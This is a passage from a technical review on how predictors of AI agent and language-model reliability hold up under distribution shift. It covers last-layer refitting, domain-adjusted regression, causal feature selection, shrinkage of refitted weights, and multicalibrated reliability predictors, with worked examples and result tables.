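3. Test all the weights together. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* compares four versions of a model on the new data: unchanged, with a new constant, with a new constant and one common factor for all weights, and fully refitted. If a new constant fits about as well as the full refit, there is no evidence that any weight changed. If the common factor is enough, noisier labels or more unmeasured causes are a better explanation than changes in particular features. With 24 features and 300 cases, however, this test can miss a change in one or two of them.

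4. Test each feature with an interaction term and control the false discovery rate. A difference that doesn't survive the correction is weak evidence of change, and an interval that lies entirely within the tolerance is good evidence against a change that matters. SGShift is a useful second opinion if the source model isn't linear or there are too many features for a separate fit.

5. Repeat the comparison on random resamples of whole users or conversations, and with another outcome label if one exists. A difference that often changes sign between resamples is probably noise, like the unstable feature rankings from small samples. If it appears for merged code but not for surviving code, it may belong to the outcome proxy rather than to the quality of the work.

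## Keeping the features and refitting the weights

A predictor that does badly in deployment may need only refitted weights. But if its features no longer carry enough information about the outcome, the evaluator has to develop new features, which usually takes much more work.

### Refitting the last layer of a network

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested which of these problems image classifiers have. All layers of such a network except the last turn a picture into a list of features, 2,048 in this case. The last layer is a linear predictor that weighs them. The pictures came from several domains, such as drawings and photographs of the same kinds of objects. The researchers treated each domain in turn as the new one and compared three ways of training:

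1. Train the whole network on the other domains only.
2. Do the same, then freeze the features and refit the last layer on labelled pictures from all domains, including the new one.
3. Train the whole network on all domains.

They tested every version on pictures from the new domain that it hadn't trained on. Refitting the last layer raised accuracy by about 10% to 15% over the best existing methods, which don't use the new domain. It usually did about as well as training the whole network on all domains, though it fell about 5% short on a few. Most of the drop in accuracy on new domains therefore came from the weights rather than the features.

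A linear predictor with thousands of features might do well whatever the features are. To check this, Rosenfeld and colleagues also refitted the last layer on features from a general-purpose network that hadn't been trained on any of these domains. These refitted predictors didn't reliably do well, so the features learned from the source domains mattered.

The paper's claim that a small amount of labelled data from the new domain would be enough is an inference. The experiment didn't test it, because the refitted layer was trained on 80% of the new domain's pictures as well as the source data. The work is also older and deals with images. The closest evidence on language models in the earlier sections comes from error detectors, where linear probes did better on a benchmark when their weights were fitted on it than when they were fitted elsewhere. That comparison didn't include retraining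 the language model, so it doesn't show how much information the frozen activations lacked.

### Rescaling the features when there are no labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues also propose a method for evaluators who have no labels from the new domain, called domain-adjusted regression. It replaces the features x of each source domain e with

Σₑ^(−1/2) x

where Σₑ is the table of the features' variances and covariances in that domain. After this step, every feature has a variance of 1 and no two features are correlated. The method then fits one set of weights to all source domains together. For a new domain, whose Σ is unknown, it uses the average of the source domains' rescalings.

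Suppose run length has a standard deviation of 10 steps on one benchmark and 40 on another. If a run one standard deviation longer than usual scores 0.2 lower on both, the weights per step are −0.02 and −0.005, and rescaling makes them equal. But if each extra step lowers the score by the same amount on both, the weights are already equal and rescaling makes them differ, as separate standardisation did in the earlier example. The method therefore helps only if success depends on how unusual a feature value is for its domain.

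The fit is also constrained so that a domain's average features have no effect on the prediction, because the new domain's averages are unknown. This constraint removes at most one direction in the space of features for each source domain. The loss is small with 2,048 features and a few domains, but an evaluator with 24 features and ten benchmarks could lose ten of the 24 directions.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the new domain, averaged over the domains of four image datasets. All three methods use the same frozen features and no labels from the new domain.

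| | Ordinary last layer | Source domains weighted equally | Domain-adjusted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

The largest gain is 3.2 points, well below what refitting with labels achieved. On DomainNet, most of the gain comes from giving each source domain equal weight.

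Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted separate weights for each domain and measured how similar they were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. On VLCS, the average similarity was 0.20 to 0.44 before rescaling and 0.59 to 0.72 after, depending on which domain they held out. So much of the apparent disagreement between the weights came from the features' scales and correlations. But VLCS is the only collection where the method didn't improve accuracy, so more similar weights don't guarantee better forecasts.

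Rescaling also can't correct a reversal in a weight's sign. If long runs are associated with failure on the benchmarks but success in deployment, detecting the reversal requires outcomes from deployment.

### Features carried to later periods

In *When Do Corrective Features Help?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features stay informative over time when the predictor is refitted. They left large forecasting models for quantities such as electricity prices unchanged and trained a small set of decision trees, the corrector, to scale the forecasts up or down. An automatic search and a language model proposed features for the corrector. One useful feature divides the expected supply of renewable power by the expected demand, since plentiful renewable power pushes prices down.

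The researchers then took the features found in one period, refitted the corrector with them for a later period, and compared its error with that of a corrector using features found for the later period. Two datasets, five forecasting models and three pairs of periods gave 30 comparisons. The median error was only 0.2% higher with the earlier features, and in 17 comparisons the errors differed by no more than 5%. But in seven the error was more than 15% higher with the earlier features, and in the worst it nearly tripled.

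The median makes transfer look better than it was, because the later period's own features often didn't help either. A corrector using them beat one without any discovered features in only 6 of the 20 combinations of dataset, forecasting model and later period. In 5 of the 30 comparisons, the error was the same with carried features, the period's own features or no discovered features.

The period's own features reduced the error by more than 10% in three combinations, all on electricity prices. In all six transfers for these combinations, the carried features did 11% to 182% worse than the period's own. They still beat the corrector without discovered features in four transfers, but roughly doubled its error in the other two.

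These failures occurred even though the method checks each corrector on recent data and can leave the forecast unchanged. That check doesn't protect against later changes.

### Using only features that cause the outcome

Some researchers instead recommend using only features that cause the outcome, because a causal effect should be more stable than a correlation. This remedy needs no target labels. In theory, a predictor that uses all direct causes has the smallest worst-case error if the new domain changes the features but not how the outcome depends on them.

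In the earlier example of skipped tests, the causal effect of skipping was −0.10, but with difficulty unmeasured, the best forecasting weight was −0.30 on the benchmark and +0.10 in deployment. An evaluator who used the causal effect as the weight would be off by 0.20 in both places. The benchmark weight would be exactly right on the benchmark but off by 0.40 in deployment. The causal weight therefore has the smaller worst-case error, but it forecasts better in deployment only if the best weight there is above −0.20, so the benchmark weight is the better choice when the shift is mild.

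*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests causal selection on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income, voting and hospital deaths. Nastl and Hardt used published research to sort the features. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking count as causes, and high blood pressure counts as an effect. Obesity is only arguably a cause, since treatment for diabetes can also lead to weight gain.

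Using all features gave the best accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, both in the source domains and in the new one. Using only causal features reduced the drop in accuracy between domains in only one task, hospital deaths, where the predictor simply gave the more common answer. In 7 of the 16 tasks, predictors that used only clear causes did little more than give the more common answer.

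In all five tasks where some features were effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. With coding agents, a user's complaint is usually an effect of bad work, so selecting only causal features would leave it out.

Defenders of causal selection can reply that the test didn't meet the theory's conditions. Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as clear causes of hospital deaths, so they almost certainly left out many real ones. When they included every arguable cause, which is a fairer test, the drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the drop with all features in 15 of the 16 tasks. Selecting causal features also doesn't make their weights causal. For example, skipping tests causes failure, but a regression that omits task difficulty still gives skipping tests a weight of −0.30.

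The shifts may also have been too mild. Nastl and Hardt confirm in simulations that causal features do best only after a strong shift, and they say their results don't contradict the theory. They also mention two clinical tasks where other research suggests causal methods help.

These replies support the theory better than its practical use. An evaluator can rarely list every cause, and without target labels it is hard to know whether a shift is strong enough for causal selection to help. But Nastl and Hardt report accuracy rather than weights, so we can't tell whether any of their tasks contained a reversal like the one for run length. Dropping an unstable feature may still be sensible if there are no labels for refitting its weight. The clearest case for dropping a feature in Nastl and Hardt's data came from predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill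 that the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain, although that skill is almost certainly a cause.

### How many labels make refitting worthwhile

With target labels, an evaluator can keep all the features and correct their weights. The question is how far to trust a new estimate from a small sample. Suppose the carried weight is wrong by d, and the local estimate, from n labelled target cases, is right on average with a standard error of s/√n. If a share λ of the final weight comes from the local estimate and the rest from the carried weight, the expected squared error is

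(1 − λ)²d² + λ²s²/n

It is smallest when

λ = d² / (d² + s²/n)

If d = 0.4 and s = 6, the typical error of the carried weight is 0.40 however many cases there are. This value of s is about right for a logistic weight when half the runs succeed and one run in eight has the feature.

| Labelled cases | Share on the local estimate | Typical error, local estimate alone | Typical error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
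| 100 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 225 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 900 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With fewer than 225 cases, replacing the old weight entirely does more harm than good. For a feature present in half the runs, s is about 4 and the break-even point is 100 cases. If the old weight is wrong by 0.2 instead of 0.4, the break-even point is four times as high.

The best mix of the carried and refitted weights can still have the wrong sign. If the carried weight is −0.2 and the true weight is +0.2, the mix averages −0.08 with 100 cases and reaches zero only at 225 cases.

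The value of d is unknown, but an evaluator can estimate its typical size from many features. Suppose the squared gaps between the local and carried weights of 24 features average 0.52 with 100 cases. Sampling error accounts for 36/100 = 0.36 of this, which leaves 0.16 for d² and gives d = 0.4. An evaluator can use the same kind of calculation to decide how far to trust a weight fitted to one person's ratings.

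A single value of d for all features works well if every weight has changed a little. If three of the 24 weights account for the whole change, d² is 1.28 for each of them. The local estimate should then get a share of 0.78 for those three weights and zero for the others. SGShift suits this case better because it sets most corrections to zero.

The number of features also matters, because each refitted weight in a linear regression adds about σ²/n to the average squared error of the forecasts, where σ² is the unexplained variance and n is the number of cases. With σ² = 0.2 and 300 cases, refitting 24 weights adds 0.016. But 300 cases can't determine the 2,048 weights of an image classifier's last layer unless the fit penalises large weights or distance from the old ones.

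### Reliability predictors moved without refitting

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) shows the risk of not refitting. Its predictor estimates whether an answer from the language model Qwen3-8B is correct. The starting score is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true or false. An algorithm then finds the group of answers and score level with the largest error, replaces that score with the actual accuracy of those answers, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. The aim is multicalibration, which means, for example, that about 70% of answers with a score of 70% are correct, both overall and within every group.

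Some groups are topics, which the researchers derived from the questions. Others depend on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or seriously considers more than one answer. Among computer-security questions with scores between 70% and 80%, a predictor corrected only by topic seemed accurate, since its scores averaged 76.1% and the model answered 74.7% of the questions correctly. But the model was correct on 50.0% of the questions where it had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% of those where it hadn't.

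Fedorova and colleagues fitted the corrections on one of four question sets and applied them unchanged to the others. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers. Each cell shows the Brier score with topic corrections, then the score with reasoning corrections, and lower scores are better.

| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on PopQA |
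|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| MMLU | 0.127 / 0.113 | 0.171 / 0.147 | 0.272 / 0.184 | 0.468 / 0.245 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.142 / 0.118 | 0.163 / 0.141 | 0.245 / 0.174 | 0.366 / 0.203 |
| TriviaQA | 0.185 / 0.128 | 0.246 / 0.164 | 0.185 / 0.164 | 0.220 / 0.159 |
| PopQA | 0.432 / 0.240 | 0.459 / 0.323 | 0.271 / 0.208 | 0.114 / 0.125 |

Reasoning corrections did better than topic corrections in all 12 moves between question sets, probably because expressed uncertainty means much the same in any of them, while topics derived from academic questions fit trivia poorly. Adding topic corrections to reasoning corrections gave the best result on the question set used for fitting, but made results worse in 11 of the 12 moves.

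Both kinds of correction always worked better when fitted on the target set than when moved from another set. Corrections moved from PopQA to MMLU were worse than no correction. Qwen3-8B gets 21% of PopQA questions and 83% of MMLU questions right, so corrections fitted on PopQA make the scores far too low for MMLU.

A simple predictor gives every answer the same probability, the model's overall accuracy p on the target. Its Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.139 for MMLU, 0.186 for MMLU-Pro, 0.236 for TriviaQA and 0.166 for PopQA. The moved reasoning corrections beat this score in 8 of 12 cases, but the moved topic corrections beat it in only one.

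That simple predictor can't separate good answers from bad ones, but it needs few labels. With 200 labelled answers, the standard error of the overall accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points. An evaluator with so few labels could keep the moved reasoning corrections and adjust all the scores to the new accuracy, as Cao did for coding agents. Fedorova and colleagues didn't test this, but it would probably help most when the two accuracies differ as much as they do between PopQA and MMLU.
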